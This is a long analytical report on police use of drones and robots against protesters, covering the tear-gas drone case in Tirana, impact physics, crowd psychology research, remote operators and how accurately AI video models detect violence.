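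The number of injured rose over the weekend. Политика's *Нови антивладини протести у Тирани, сукоби демонстраната и полиције, повређено 35 особа* (2026) gave an early count of 35, and UNN gave 61. Heute's *72 Verletzte! Eskalation bei Protesten in Albanien* (2026) put the weekend total at 72 and also mentioned barricades and Molotov cocktails. One protester was in critical condition, according to OBCT's *Protests in Albania, Tirana is burning* (2026). These figures cover the clashes as a whole and don't separate out injuries from drones, which could number anywhere from zero to several dozen.

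Much else is unconfirmed, including who flew the drones, who ordered the drops, how many canisters fell, what they weighed and how high the drones flew. The Albanian newspaper that examined the fallen drone asked in its headline whether the technology was Israeli. Someone with the wreckage should be able to find out from the part numbers. If it was Israeli, a system first used on crowds in Gaza would have reached a European capital in less than nine years.

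The claim that this was Europe's first use of tear-gas drones on a crowd may well be true, but nobody has shown it. Sula reports only that it was a first for the Albanian police, so "the first in Albania" is the safer description. *Lethal in Disguise 2* found no confirmed use outside Israel and the Palestinian territories, which makes a European case before 2023 unlikely. But in the nearly four years between then and the Tirana case, drones became cheaper and many more police forces bought them.

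### How hard a falling canister hits

A canister dropped on a crowd may land on someone's head. School physics gives an upper limit on how hard it hits. If a drone hovers at height *h* and lets go of a canister of mass *m*, gravity can give the canister at most this much energy:

*E* = *mgh*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a 0.2-kilogram canister dropped from 30 metres, *E* is 0.2 × 9.8 × 30, or about 59 joules. Without air resistance, the canister would land at about 24 metres per second, or 54 miles per hour. A baseball thrown at 64 miles per hour has about the same energy.

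Air resistance would reduce the energy of a canister 4 centimetres wide and 12 long by roughly a tenth if it fell end first and a third if it fell on its side. A drone moving at 10 metres per second would add only about 10 joules, but the canister would land up to 25 metres ahead of the point where the pilot released it.

The best-known injury threshold comes from a 1977 study by the US Army's Human Engineering Laboratory. It put "extensive damage" at 90 foot-pounds, or about 120 joules, above which severe injury was highly likely. The canister in the example has half that energy. To reach 120 joules, the drone would have to drop it from 61 metres, or drop a canister weighing about 0.4 kilograms from 30 metres.

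This doesn't show that the 30-metre drop is safe, because the army's researchers tested rubber balls about an inch across, and a canister may be metal, with a hard rim. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights point out that energy alone can be a badly misleading measure. A single birdshot pellet leaves the gun with about 8 joules, far below the threshold, yet birdshot can kill at close range and blind people from much farther away. The pellet's energy goes into a spot three millimetres wide. A canister that lands flat spreads its energy over an area more than a hundred times as large, so it is unlikely to break the skin the way a pellet does. A blow to the skull can still cause concussion or bleeding in the brain, and a canister that lands on its rim concentrates the force. There is no agreed threshold for eyes, and the Swiss review called for specialists in ballistics, forensics and eye medicine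 to work one out together.

The calculation is more useful for comparing a drone with a launcher on the ground. If an officer fires the same canister at 45 degrees, so that it peaks at 30 metres and lands about 120 metres away, it needs about 118 joules before air resistance, half to climb and half to travel forward. It leaves the barrel with the same energy if the officer fires straight at someone. So a canister dropped from 30 metres hits with about half the energy of one fired correctly, and it can't be fired flat at a face.

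Two things offset this advantage. People often see a canister coming from a police line, while one dropped from overhead can arrive without warning. It also takes about two and a half seconds to fall 30 metres, during which the pilot can't stop it and someone may walk underneath. A lighter canister would reduce the danger more than a better pilot would. The Cyclone's cartridges burned up after release, which suggests that at least one designer had considered this risk.

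The drone itself is the heaviest object above the crowd, and it can fall. A 5-kilogram drone falling from 30 metres can land with almost 1,500 joules of energy, about 12 times the army's threshold, and its rotors may still be turning. One came down in Tirana, and the farmers in Haryana were trying to bring down the drones above them. American emergency departments treated more than 3,700 people for drone injuries between 2015 and 2020. Most had cuts, often to their fingers, which suggests that many were handling the drones. The safety advice published with those figures was to avoid flying over crowds, but a drone has to fly over protesters to drop tear gas on them.

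## Does distance between police and crowd calm or inflame?

A safer weapon can still injure more people if it angers a crowd and police then fire it more often. Supporters of machines expect police to fire less often, because an operator out of reach of thrown bottles can wait. Researchers have studied for decades how protests turn violent, but almost all of their evidence concerns officers on foot.

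### How a peaceful crowd turns on the police

The British psychologists Stephen Reicher, Clifford Stott and John Drury developed one influential explanation, the elaborated social identity model. Reicher set out an early version in *The Battle of Westminster*, a study of a clash between students and police in November 1988. According to the model, people in a crowd act on a shared sense of who belongs with them and how people like them behave, and police can change both.

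Suppose most people in a crowd want to protest peacefully and a few want a fight. At first the majority see those few as outsiders. Then, roughly, this happens:

1. Police see some violence, or expect it, and treat the whole crowd as a threat.
2. People who have done nothing wrong find police pushing, hitting or gassing them, and decide that the police are in the wrong.
3. They now have something in common with everyone else in the crowd, including the people who came to fight.
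4. Fighting back starts to seem justified and, with so many others on the same side, possible.
5. People who urge calm lose influence, and people who want to fight gain it.
6. Police now face a hostile crowd, which seems to confirm their first judgment, and they use more force.

In *Variability in the collective behaviour of England fans at Euro2004*, Stott, Adang and colleagues (2007) give the example of the British poll tax riot. After some demonstrators sat down on the march route, police saw the whole crowd as a threat and used force fairly indiscriminately. People who had kept away from the troublemakers then began to side with them.

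According to the model, police can use force without starting a riot. If officers grab the man who threw a bottle and leave the people around him alone, those people may well approve. Reicher, Stott and colleagues (2004), in *An integrated approach to crowd psychology and public order policing*, therefore advise police to give equal priority to helping peaceful people do what they came to do and controlling the others.

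Adang's *Initiation and Escalation of Collective Violence* used systematic observations around 60 football matches and 77 protests in the Netherlands, all considered risky. Even in the worst incidents, relatively few people committed violence. Tear gas dropped into a crowd like that will mostly reach people who haven't attacked anyone, which is what police should avoid according to the model.

### Lisbon and Albufeira, 2004

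The model's best-known field test was the 2004 European football championship in Portugal. England's fans had a reputation for rioting, and two police forces dealt with them differently. The force that covered the cities where England played based its plan on advice from Stott and the Dutch researcher Otto Adang. It put small numbers of officers in ordinary uniform among the fans and kept riot squads nearby but out of sight. The force that covered small towns, including the resort of Albufeira, preferred a more visible show of strength.

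Stott and Adang's team watched the crowds around every England match, spoke to about 74 fans, and collected 102 online questionnaires before and after the tournament. On the night before England's first match, 400 to 500 fans gathered in a Lisbon square with about 15 uniformed officers in view. Police cleared the road and used rough force to detain a few people, and some fans threw things. A group of 15 to 30 then advanced on the police line. Another England fan ran out of the crowd, faced the group and shouted, "We're English, where's your pride?" The group stopped and moved off.

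Nine days later, about 75 Croatian fans walked into the same square, and some covered their faces and collected bottles. Some England fans got ready to fight. After about ten minutes, one of these England fans walked over to an officer and explained what was happening, and the Croatians soon dispersed.

In Albufeira, around 20 England fans attacked a bar with chairs and tables while hundreds of others stood nearby. Police charged the attackers with batons, then knocked down a fan who was moving away and cursing the attackers for starting trouble. After somebody threw a plastic chair, police charged the entire crowd, and some of the people they were dispersing turned round to fight.

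Scientific American reported that Portugal used about seven police officers per 100 fans at high-risk matches during the 2004 European Championship, compared with 50 per 100 at the 2000 tournament. It also reported one arrest of an English fan for violence in 2004, compared with nearly 1,000 in 2000. The 2004 figure must leave out Albufeira, where police arrested and charged 12 England fans on the first night of rioting alone. China Daily (2006) put the number held there at about 50.

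A second analysis, *Tackling football hooliganism* (Stott, Adang and colleagues, 2008), combined a fan survey with structured observations. Four observers attended each match and recorded, usually every 15 minutes, what fans and police were doing, according to the catalogue entry for the data, *Crowd Dynamics, Policing and Hooliganism at Euro 2004*. Stott and his colleagues concluded that the policing style largely explained the calm.

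That may be right, but a city square and a strip of bars at two in the morning differ in more ways than their policing. The researchers had also helped shape the Lisbon plan they were evaluating. British banning orders kept more than 2,500 people at home, which might explain some of the improvement since 2000, though not the difference between Lisbon and Albufeira. In Albufeira, fans attacked the bar before the police charged, so the policing there probably better explains how the fight spread than how it began.

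### Officers whose job is to talk

Police in Lisbon kept officers close to the crowd and their riot gear at a distance. In an interview with the Police Academy of the Netherlands, Adang said that riot squads often wait far away and then intervene harshly when nothing else will work. Officers already in contact with a crowd can tell one man to stop throwing beer and remove him if he doesn't, and the people around him understand why.

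Sweden made this contact a formal part of protest policing. Police Chief Magazine's *Leveraging Crowd Psychology to Prevent Violence* dates the new model to 2005 and calls Sweden's dialogue police the first unit of their kind. These officers negotiate with protesters, carry messages between them and commanders, and leave enforcement to others. At first, some people suspected a trick, according to an article published by the RCMP, Canada's national police. Commanders and demonstrators came to accept the unit after finding that both sides were more likely to get what they wanted when dialogue officers were there.

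The evaluations are encouraging but not very strong. Williams, in *Policing football in Sweden*, analysed 1,433 survey responses and interviewed 20 police officers and 11 supporters. He found less potential for conflict where police did more to help fans with their lawful plans. Stott, Havelund and Williams, in *Policing football crowds in Sweden*, observed the same approach for three years. Researchers who favour the approach did much of this work, and they didn't randomly choose which matches had dialogue officers.

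Dialogue also has limits. In April 2022, crowds in Sweden rioted over a provocateur's tour of Quran burnings. Police Chief Magazine's *Protecting Democracy Preserving Order* concludes that when a crowd's main aim is to attack the police, officers must be able to switch quickly from talking to defending themselves. A drone that kept officers away from the stones thrown at them might have been useful there.

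### What happens in the days after police use force

If the model is right, violence should tend to increase after police use force on crowds. Ives and Lewis (2020), in *From Rallies to Riots*, found that peaceful protests were more likely to turn violent after recent repression or when nobody had organized them. However, Pinckney, in *Why Do Peaceful Protests “Turn Violent”?*, found that violence in resistance campaigns became more likely only after governments had repressed peaceful actions at a high rate for a long time.

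The most detailed American figures come from *Police Use of Force and Protest Dynamics*, a draft paper that uses a database of more than 210,000 protest events between 2017 and 2024. Its statistical models cover the period after the George Floyd protests began in May 2020. They relate the number of injuries on one day to how many protests involved police force on that day and on earlier days, while allowing for weekly patterns and for the tendency of bad days to cluster. A simplified version looks like this:

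*injuries today* = *b*₀ × *force today* + *b*₁ × *force yesterday* + … + *what recent injuries would predict* + *error*

The table gives the statistically significant values of *b* for reported injuries to protesters. Each is the change associated with one more protest at which police used the weapon.

| Days after police used force | Projectiles | Tear gas, pepper spray and similar agents |
|---|---|---|
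| Same day | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| 1 | – | +0.7 |
| 3 | – | −0.8 |
| 4 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| 5 | +1.1 | – |
| 6 | +1.0 | – |

Each additional protest with projectiles was also associated with about 1.5 more police injuries five days later. Property damage was higher on days when police used chemical agents but slightly lower the day after.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The model uses daily national totals, so an injury in Portland can appear to result from tear gas in Atlanta. Injury figures are missing for about 79% of events. Police used projectiles at only one protest every 25 days on average, so a few violent weeks could account for much of the pattern. The draft presents its findings as associations, not causal effects.

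*The Backlash Effect of State Coercion* (Castro, 2024) found a different result for projectiles in Chile, using daily data on what police did and where during the protests that began in October 2019. Protest tended to increase after arrests and beatings and decrease after rubber bullets. Castro measured whether people protested, not whether they were violent, so her finding doesn't contradict the American one. The decrease after rubber bullets may also be a failure of policing, because frightening peaceful people into staying home undermines their right to protest, which police are supposed to protect.

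*How State and Protester Violence Affect Protest Dynamics* argues that moderate repression should bring more people out the next day by making them angry, while severe repression should keep them away. If so, a government could reduce protest by being brutal enough, and a fall in protest would be weak evidence that its machines had calmed anyone.

### Police use force where they expect trouble

All of these comparisons have the same weakness. Reynolds-Stenson (2017) notes that the threat a protest poses to the authorities consistently predicts whether they will repress it, so the protests where police used force were already more likely to turn violent.

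This can make force appear to have a large effect when it has none. Suppose there are 100 protests, and police use of force has no effect on whether violence follows the next day. Half of the 20 tense protests lead to violence, as do 5% of the 80 calm ones. Police use force at 15 of the tense protests and five of the calm ones. Violence then follows 39% of the protests where police used force and 8% of the rest, so force seems to make violence five times as likely.

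The error can also go the other way. Police may fire most at the peak of a protest wave, and protest usually declines after a peak, which could explain some of what Castro found about rubber bullets.

*Police Repression and Protest Behavior* follows people connected to a student in Chile who was killed by a stray police bullet during a large protest. Chance played a large part in which school lost a student, so the result depends less on which crowds police thought dangerous. School attendance on protest days suggested that the killing deterred his schoolmates for a while, but not people who merely lived near the shooting. Two years later, police violence had increased support for a student boycott.

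*Justification of violence, ideological preferences, and exposure to protests* (2025) compares changes in opinion among Chileans who lived near actively policed protests with changes among those who didn't. Living nearby made people, mainly centrists, more willing to justify violence against the police. But the actively policed protests may have been rowdier, so residents could have been reacting to the whole event rather than just the policing. Saying in a survey that violence is justified also doesn't mean someone would commit it.

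Selection bias probably inflates the American injury figures, perhaps by a lot. It is less of a problem for the accounts from Albufeira and the poll tax march, where observers could see or reconstruct who changed sides and when. There is fairly good evidence that indiscriminate force can spread a fight, but poor evidence on how often it does or how many injuries it adds.

### Is it easier to hurt someone from far away?

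Whether machines would lead to more force depends partly on their operators. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which people were less willing to hurt a victim on command when the victim was physically close.

More recent experiments have used ladybugs. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes one in which the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues asked 317 students to test an insect-killing machine. Each student had to kill at least two of ten ladybugs and could kill them all. The machine was fake and hurt no ladybugs. Students who worked by video link chose to kill more than those who sat beside the machine. Telling them the machine was across the country, instead of in the same building, made no significant difference.

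Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, repeated the experiment with 205 students whose data were usable. Those in another room killed an average of 4.96 ladybugs beyond the minimum, compared with 4.37 for those beside the machine, but the difference could easily be chance. The remote group felt less bad about the killing, scoring 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative feeling, compared with 5.91 for the group beside the machine. Students who felt less bad also tended to kill more, but they rated their feelings only afterwards, so it is hard to say which came first.

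The experiments involved students and ladybugs rather than police and protesters, and Katz and colleagues warn against generalizing. For policing, the bigger difference is that the ladybugs posed no threat to the students, as a crowd may to officers. Moving an officer away from a crowd may reduce both the reluctance to hurt people, which discourages firing, and the fear of getting hurt, which can prompt it. The experiments measure only the reluctance. They give some reason to doubt that distance makes operators gentler, but they can't show which effect is larger.

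Studies of military drone crews don't settle the question either. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* cites a US Air Force study in which 4% of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress, compared with an estimated 12% to 17% of veterans of close combat in Iraq or Afghanistan. But *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) argues that physical distance doesn't reliably create moral distance, because operators may see people close up on a screen but be unable to help them. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review from August 2026, cites preliminary evidence of more moral distress and burnout among operators who carry out strikes than among those who only watch.

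Military crews who feel distress after a strike did not necessarily show restraint before it. They may also follow one person for hours or days, while a police pilot over a march would see strangers for a few minutes, mostly from above.

### What a machine would change in a crowd

The strongest argument that machines could calm a crowd is that they might help police distinguish violent people from the rest. A camera above Albufeira would have shown about 20 people attacking a bar and hundreds who weren't. A commander who could see this and had no frightened officers to rescue could have waited or sent a few people to arrest the attackers. Keeping officers at a distance would also remove the line of shields and helmets that crowds often react to.

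But the picture leaves a lot out. The man who stopped the advance in Lisbon ran toward a hostile group and shouted aggressively. On a silent video feed, he would have looked like one of the most dangerous people in the square, and an operator might well have shot him. An officer a few metres away could at least hear what he was saying.

The fan who warned police about the Croatians needed an officer to walk up to. A police force could preserve that contact by keeping dialogue officers in the crowd and using drones only as cameras. If it bought drones so it could withdraw its officers, it would lose the part of the Lisbon plan that seems to have mattered most.

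The choice of weapon matters at least as much as who releases it. A sponge round that hits a man as he throws a brick may look fair to the people beside him. Gas dropped from a drone also affects those people, including the woman telling him to stop. The baton charge in Albufeira was similarly indiscriminate. Crowds may also react more angrily to an attacker they can't see, argue with or surrender to, though that is a guess. The events in Haryana and Tirana can't confirm it or rule it out, because police there were also using force from the ground.

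The model also gives reason to worry about force that is easy for police to use. Good Authority's *Why ICE is responding to protests with repression* cites research suggesting that agencies with repressive equipment and an adversarial culture may be more likely to use force. An armed drone adds to that equipment. If operators use it early, on people whom officers would have ignored or talked to, they may provoke the violence they were watching for.

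### Warnings from a loudspeaker

Police can also use drones to speak to people. In August 2026, police used a drone over a street in Istanbul's Fatih district to flash lights, announce that drinking alcohol there was prohibited and tell people to leave immediately. Bianet's *Turkish police deploy loudspeaker-equipped drones to disperse public drinkers* (2026) describes a similar announcement on the Üsküdar shoreline. Istanbul police said they had used the technology for about a year and in all 39 districts.

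Many social media users found the scene dystopian, but their views are little evidence of how the people underneath reacted. Bianet gives no figures on how many of those people left, and they were drinking in public rather than protesting.

Police are supposed to warn a crowd before using gas, but people at the back of a large protest often can't hear an officer at the front. Police could fly a loudspeaker drone over each part of the crowd to announce which streets are open and repeat the message in several languages. A drone with a microphone and a person listening would be better than one that plays a recording, because someone who wants to leave and finds the street blocked needs a way to tell the police. If the same drone also carries gas, people may run when it arrives, before they hear the message.

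### The comparison that is missing

None of the studies above measured how a crowd reacts to a police drone or robot, or how readily a remote operator fires at protesters. Researchers could test the operators first, in training exercises, by randomly assigning officers either to stand in a staged crowd or to watch the same scene through a drone. Actors would throw soft objects, raise phones and shout, while researchers recorded how long each group of officers waited before firing, how often they fired and how many harmless people they hit. Researchers could also adapt *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, an experiment on giving and passing on orders. Its participants watched a person's hands on a screen while ordering a robot to give that person a real electric shock. A version that varied distance and danger would be more informative than the experiments with ladybugs.

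Measuring the effect on crowds requires a field trial, and football matches would be a good first setting because they are frequent and predictable. Several police forces could agree on a list of similar fixtures and draw lots to decide which get unarmed loudspeaker drones and which get officers giving the same warnings on foot. Independent coders would count thrown objects, injuries, arrests and the time people took to leave, and researchers would survey fans afterwards. Drawing lots would prevent selection bias, because police couldn't save the drones for the matches that worried them.

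Such a trial would have to be large. If one event in ten normally turned seriously violent, researchers would need about 430 events with drones and 430 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that drones had halved the rate. Counting smaller incidents, such as thrown bottles, would probably require fewer events. Armed machines are harder to test ethically, but where a commander had already authorized sponge rounds, police could randomly assign whether the person with authority to fire them stood in the street or watched on a screen.

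## Can software tell a threat from a protester?

An operator watching a crowd on a screen still decides who in it is dangerous, but an autonomous machine would have to work that out from its sensor data. Before firing a sponge round at the man in the earlier example, who draws back an arm while holding something, the machine would have to determine at least four things.

1. Is he violent now, as opposed to a minute ago?
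2. Is he about to hurt someone, so that waiting is dangerous?
3. Who else might the round hit? There could be a child behind him, or a medic or journalist beside him.
4. Would something milder stop him, such as a warning or two officers walking up to him?

### What cameras measure and what the law asks

*Crowd Scene Analysis using Deep Learning Techniques* (2025) divides the software analysis of crowd footage into counting, detecting and tracking objects, analysing motion, analysing behaviour, spotting anomalies and predicting what a crowd will do. All of these tasks start from things a camera can record, such as people's positions, speed and posture and the shapes in their hands, but whether police may lawfully use force depends on other things.

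| What a camera can measure | What police need to know |
|---|---|
| A raised arm and a bottle-shaped object | Does he mean to throw it at someone? |
| Forty people running toward a police line | Are they attacking, or fleeing something behind them? |
| Six people per square metre | Could they leave if police told them to? |
| One person bent over another on the ground | Is this a beating or first aid? |
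| Nobody moving after a warning | Did they hear it? |

Officers, too, have to interpret what they see, and they often get it wrong. But they can also use what they heard a minute ago, or ask questions. How well software interprets what it detects is partly an empirical question, and the answers have changed quickly.

### Spotting violence in a short clip

Software is now good at the coarsest version of the task, detecting whether a clip shows any violence. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models on 799 clips from XD-Violence, a standard test collection that includes 101 riots. The models had to classify each clip by whether a security operator should look at it. The best two systems scored about 0.97 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of flagged clips that are violent with the share of violent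 clips that get flagged.

About 62% of those clips are violent, so a system that flagged every clip would score 0.77. Most of the clips come from films and online videos, where someone has pointed the camera at the action. Even so, 0.97 is a strong result and good evidence that software can recognize a riot.

Most of the clips were also clear-cut. Two people independently judged a sample, and both were unsure about a clip of threatening stares. Police have to judge imminence in moments like that one, so a collection of obvious fights is a poor test of how software would perform.

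Scores drop on footage from fixed cameras. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap Google model, on surveillance clips of one to three seconds. When asked only to spot abnormal behaviour, the model missed nearly all of it. When given a list of events to look for, it caught 53% in the best case, and 81% of its flags were right, for an F1 of 0.64. On a second, harder set of clips, its F1 was at most 0.48. A larger or newer model would probably do better. One to three seconds is also very little footage to judge from, but a machine that had to fire before someone threw a bottle wouldn't have much more.

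Accuracy falls further when the scenes are unfamiliar. Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance*, trained small models to detect violence in one collection of video clips and tested them on others. The models classified up to 99% of new clips correctly when the clips came from the collection used in training, but 58% to 72% when they came from the other two. Training on two collections raised accuracy on the third to between 67% and 79%. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time on a collection split evenly between violent and peaceful clips.

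*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tested software that learns what is normal in a scene and flags whatever looks different. On the scene it had learned, the software ranked a randomly chosen abnormal frame above a randomly chosen normal one 70% of the time on average. On other scenes the average was 50%, no better than chance. Rashidi used a deliberately simple detector, so better ones may work better on new scenes. A more basic problem is that such software flags what is unusual, which may not be dangerous. The anomalies in the test were things like bicycles on a footpath, and five thousand people sitting peacefully in a road would also be very unusual.

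### Who is attacking whom

To choose a target in a fight, software has to tell who is attacking whom. *A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 AI models on who did what to whom in 2,683 short clips, most of which showed aggression. On multiple-choice questions with four to eight options, the best model answered 47% correctly, while 34 human volunteers averaged 83.5%. The models averaged 27% on questions that required them to identify the attacker, the action and the victim all correctly.

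The models' mistakes were mostly dangerous ones. When asked what role a person played, they labelled 37% of victims and 32% of bystanders as aggressors. Baker and colleagues suspect that the models often treat being close to the action, or just easy to see, as a sign of aggression. If so, they would be especially likely to mislabel a medic kneeling over an injured protester, or the England fan in Lisbon who ran shouting at a hostile group and got it to back off.

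Four of the stronger models also classified the behaviour in clips as socially appropriate or not. On the harmless clips, most scored around 60% or less, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results will become outdated. The tests included GPT-5.1 and many models that anyone can download, but not the newest frontier models, which may do much better. The volunteers were not officers under attack, and nobody has given the same test to officers at a protest. Some of the difficulty doesn't depend on the model, because the clips last about six seconds on average, which is often too short to show who started a fight.

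A model's definition of violence also depends on who wrote its rules or labelled its training images. *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis* (2026) describes an influential set of protest images that crowdsourced workers rated for violence. Their ratings reflect how violent a scene looks to strangers, which is a different standard from the Human Rights Committee's definition of violence.

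Written rules can count police equipment as evidence against a crowd. One rule in *Linguistic Relative Policy Optimization for Video Anomaly Reasoning* (2026) has a video model classify a protest scene as a riot if tear gas, shields or riot gear appear together with hostile crowd behaviour, but police usually bring the gas and the shields. If an armed drone followed this rule, dropping tear gas would make it more likely to classify the scene as a riot afterwards.

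### The view from a drone

None of these violence tests focused on protests filmed from the air, where people appear smaller and their heads and shoulders hide part of their bodies. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field, describes one well-known collection distinguished by how tiny the people in it appear.

A drone camera that covers a whole crowd may record too little detail to tell a phone from a bottle. If a 4K image, 3,840 pixels wide, covers 100 metres of a square, each pixel covers about 2.6 centimetres. A 15-centimetre phone is then about six pixels long and a 25-centimetre bottle about ten, before any blur. Zooming in until the image covers 20 metres makes both five times as long, which may be enough to tell them apart. But the camera then no longer covers the other 80 metres, including whatever someone holding the bottle is reacting to. Several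 cameras would help, but they would make the drone heavier.

Good training footage is also scarce. *Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones* (2026) reports that strict rules on flying over crowds make such video hard to get. Its dataset instead uses public videos of places like shopping streets and tourist attractions, limited to those in which individual heads were distinguishable. The resulting benchmark tests whether software can count and follow people, which is useful for seeing where a crush might develop but not for identifying who in the crowd is violent.

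### France's algorithmic cameras

The best public evidence from real streets and stations comes from France. A May 2023 law let police and transport operators run software on live video from fixed cameras and drones, as an experiment tied to the 2024 Paris Olympics. The software alerts a person, who decides what to do. The law allowed its use only at sporting, recreational or cultural events, which excluded protests.

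*Médaille d'or de la surveillance pour la France* (2024), an article from the French human rights league (LDH), quotes a government decree that lists eight events the software may look for. None is a fight or an assault; the closest is the presence or use of a weapon.

The law also created an independent evaluation committee, the Comité d'évaluation. The table draws on its 2025 report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées*. RATP runs the Paris metro, and SNCF runs the national railway.

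| Event | Alerts | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | RATP 1,546; SNCF 893 | 21%; 26% |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police 21 | 0% |
| Crowd too dense | RATP 346; Paris police 401 | 12%; 10% |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police 2 | 0% |
| Abandoned object | RATP 193; SNCF 629 | 78%; 67% |
| Weapon | Tested only in Cannes; no count | Many, fewer in later tests |
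| Person on the ground after a fall | Dropped by Paris police after early tests | Many |
| Fire | Paris police 7 | 43% |

The software did best with events it could measure almost directly, such as a person crossing a line, and worse when it had to interpret what it saw. It mistook benches, puddles, cleaning equipment and sometimes seated people, particularly homeless people, for abandoned luggage. At the Cannes film festival, outstretched arms and a person scratching their nose set off weapon alerts, while the software missed some of the guns that police officers were carrying. By the Christmas market, with lower cameras and better settings, it flagged soldiers' rifles, but also a toy gun from a fairground stall, and it still confused bag straps and pushchairs with weapons.

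The poor results on falls matter for any armed machine, because it has to detect when someone it has hit, or someone running from it, falls. In Cannes, the software once mistook the pavement for a person lying on the ground.

Even correct alerts rarely led to action. Of RATP's 1,222 correct alerts about forbidden areas, 11 were useful in practice, as was one of its 305 correct alerts about density. During the Cannes festival, the system raised 37,194 alarms. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them and did not need to send anyone out for any. Paris police found the system more useful at the Paralympics, where the command room acted on 55 alerts.

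These figures come from 2024 software, and newer systems would presumably make fewer basic mistakes. Rain, darkness, high camera mountings and dense crowds all made detection worse, and a protest can easily involve all four. The zeros in the table are weak evidence, because operators often set the thresholds high to avoid false alerts and seldom checked what the software had missed. The committee thought that sudden crowd movements, which may matter most at a protest, had produced too few alerts to judge.

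The programme has nevertheless continued past its original end date of March 31, 2025. That April, the Constitutional Council struck out an extension because it had nothing to do with the transport security bill that contained it, according to a legal filing by La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the cameras. A Sénat review found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or dropping it, but gave several reasons for a longer trial. Parliament later extended the trial to the end of 2027.

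In 2026 the government proposed December 31, 2030 instead. Its amendment, filed with the Assemblée nationale, also covers cameras on aircraft. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues from the Green group tried and failed to keep the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software was effective. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the resulting security law, known as RIPOST, on August 14 (reported in RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026)).

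La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that the experiment now runs until 2030 and that police can also use the software around buildings and public places especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Each authorization lasts up to three months, and police can renew it for as long as the threat lasts. The law still doesn't make protests a purpose of the system, but a march could presumably pass one of these buildings while the software is running.

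### Twenty violent people among ten thousand

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong about most of the people it flags, if violent people are rare. Suppose 10,000 people are at a march and 20 are violent. A detector that catches 95% of the violent people and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag 19 violent people and about 200 nonviolent people.

- It flags 19 of the 20 violent people.
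- It also flags 2% of the other 9,980, which is about 200 people.

So it flags about 219 people, and 19 of them, or 9%, are violent. The general formula is:

*share of flags that are right* = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the proportion of the crowd that is violent, *c* the proportion of violent people the detector catches, and *f* the proportion of peaceful people it wrongly flags. The same detector would look excellent on a test set where half the examples are violent, because 98% of its flags would be right.

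Cutting the wrong flags matters far more than catching the last violent person. The table keeps the catch rate at 95%.

| Peaceful people wrongly flagged | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 200 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 66% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 95% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a machine that fired at everyone it flagged would still hit about ten peaceful people along with the 19 violent ones. None of the studies above shows a rate that low for individuals in a real crowd.

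The example also assumes that the detector checks each person once, but a real one would keep checking. If it made an independent check every minute for two hours, a 0.1% error rate would flag about 11% of the peaceful marchers at least once, or more than 1,100 people. Real errors aren't independent, since software that mistakes a woman's umbrella for a club will probably keep doing so. The true number would therefore be lower, but still well above the ten flagged by a single check.

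A supporter of automation could fairly object that nobody would point the detector at the whole march, but its accuracy in a smaller group would depend on how well it classified peaceful people near a fight. In a group of 50 people in which 20 are attacking a shop, even the 2% detector would produce 19 right flags and, on average, less than one wrong one, if peaceful people there were no harder to classify than elsewhere. Baker and colleagues' results suggest that they are much harder. If the detector wrongly flagged 32% of the other 30 people, as the models did with bystanders, it would flag about ten of them, and about a third of its flags would be wrong. Someone would also have to choose the group, and that person may be able to choose the target too.

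### What better vision would leave undecided

Suppose the software makes no visual errors. It correctly identifies that the man is holding a glass bottle and that he threw one 20 seconds ago, and it correctly predicts that he is about to throw this one at a police line. These results answer the first three of the four questions, but they don't establish whether a milder step would work.

Some of what the software lacks is just information that police could supply, such as where their officers are, which streets are open and whether the loudspeaker warning was audible at that spot. The software might combine these facts faster than a commander could.

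The rest is a prediction about something that hasn't happened, such as what the man would do if an officer called out to him. A model could learn to make such predictions from past incidents, but the records only show what happened after the step police took, not what would have happened if they had taken a different one. Officers also tend to wait in cases that look less serious. Trials in which police deliberately tried milder steps would give the software better examples. A language model can already write a sensible paragraph on whether a warning would be enough, but its answers would still need to be checked against what happened.

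Even accurate predictions wouldn't determine which risk police should take. Suppose waiting ten seconds carries a 5% chance that the bottle cuts an officer, and firing carries a 1% chance that the round blinds the man or someone next to him. A legislature or commander could choose a cutoff in advance, but Heyns objects to settling such questions on hypothetical facts, and sharper cameras wouldn't resolve his objection.

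If a machine that picks its own targets mistakes a phone for a bottle, somebody may lose an eye. Errors matter much less in software that can only block a shot a person has chosen. Mistaking a backpack for a child, for example, usually delays the shot by a few seconds.

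## Does the person who approves really decide?

If software flags a man in a crowd and an operator has to approve the shot, the operator is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. The case for human authorization depends on operators doing this. They may not, because people who work with a machine tend to accept its suggestions without checking them properly, a habit called automation bias. They can also miss a danger because the machine didn't flag it.

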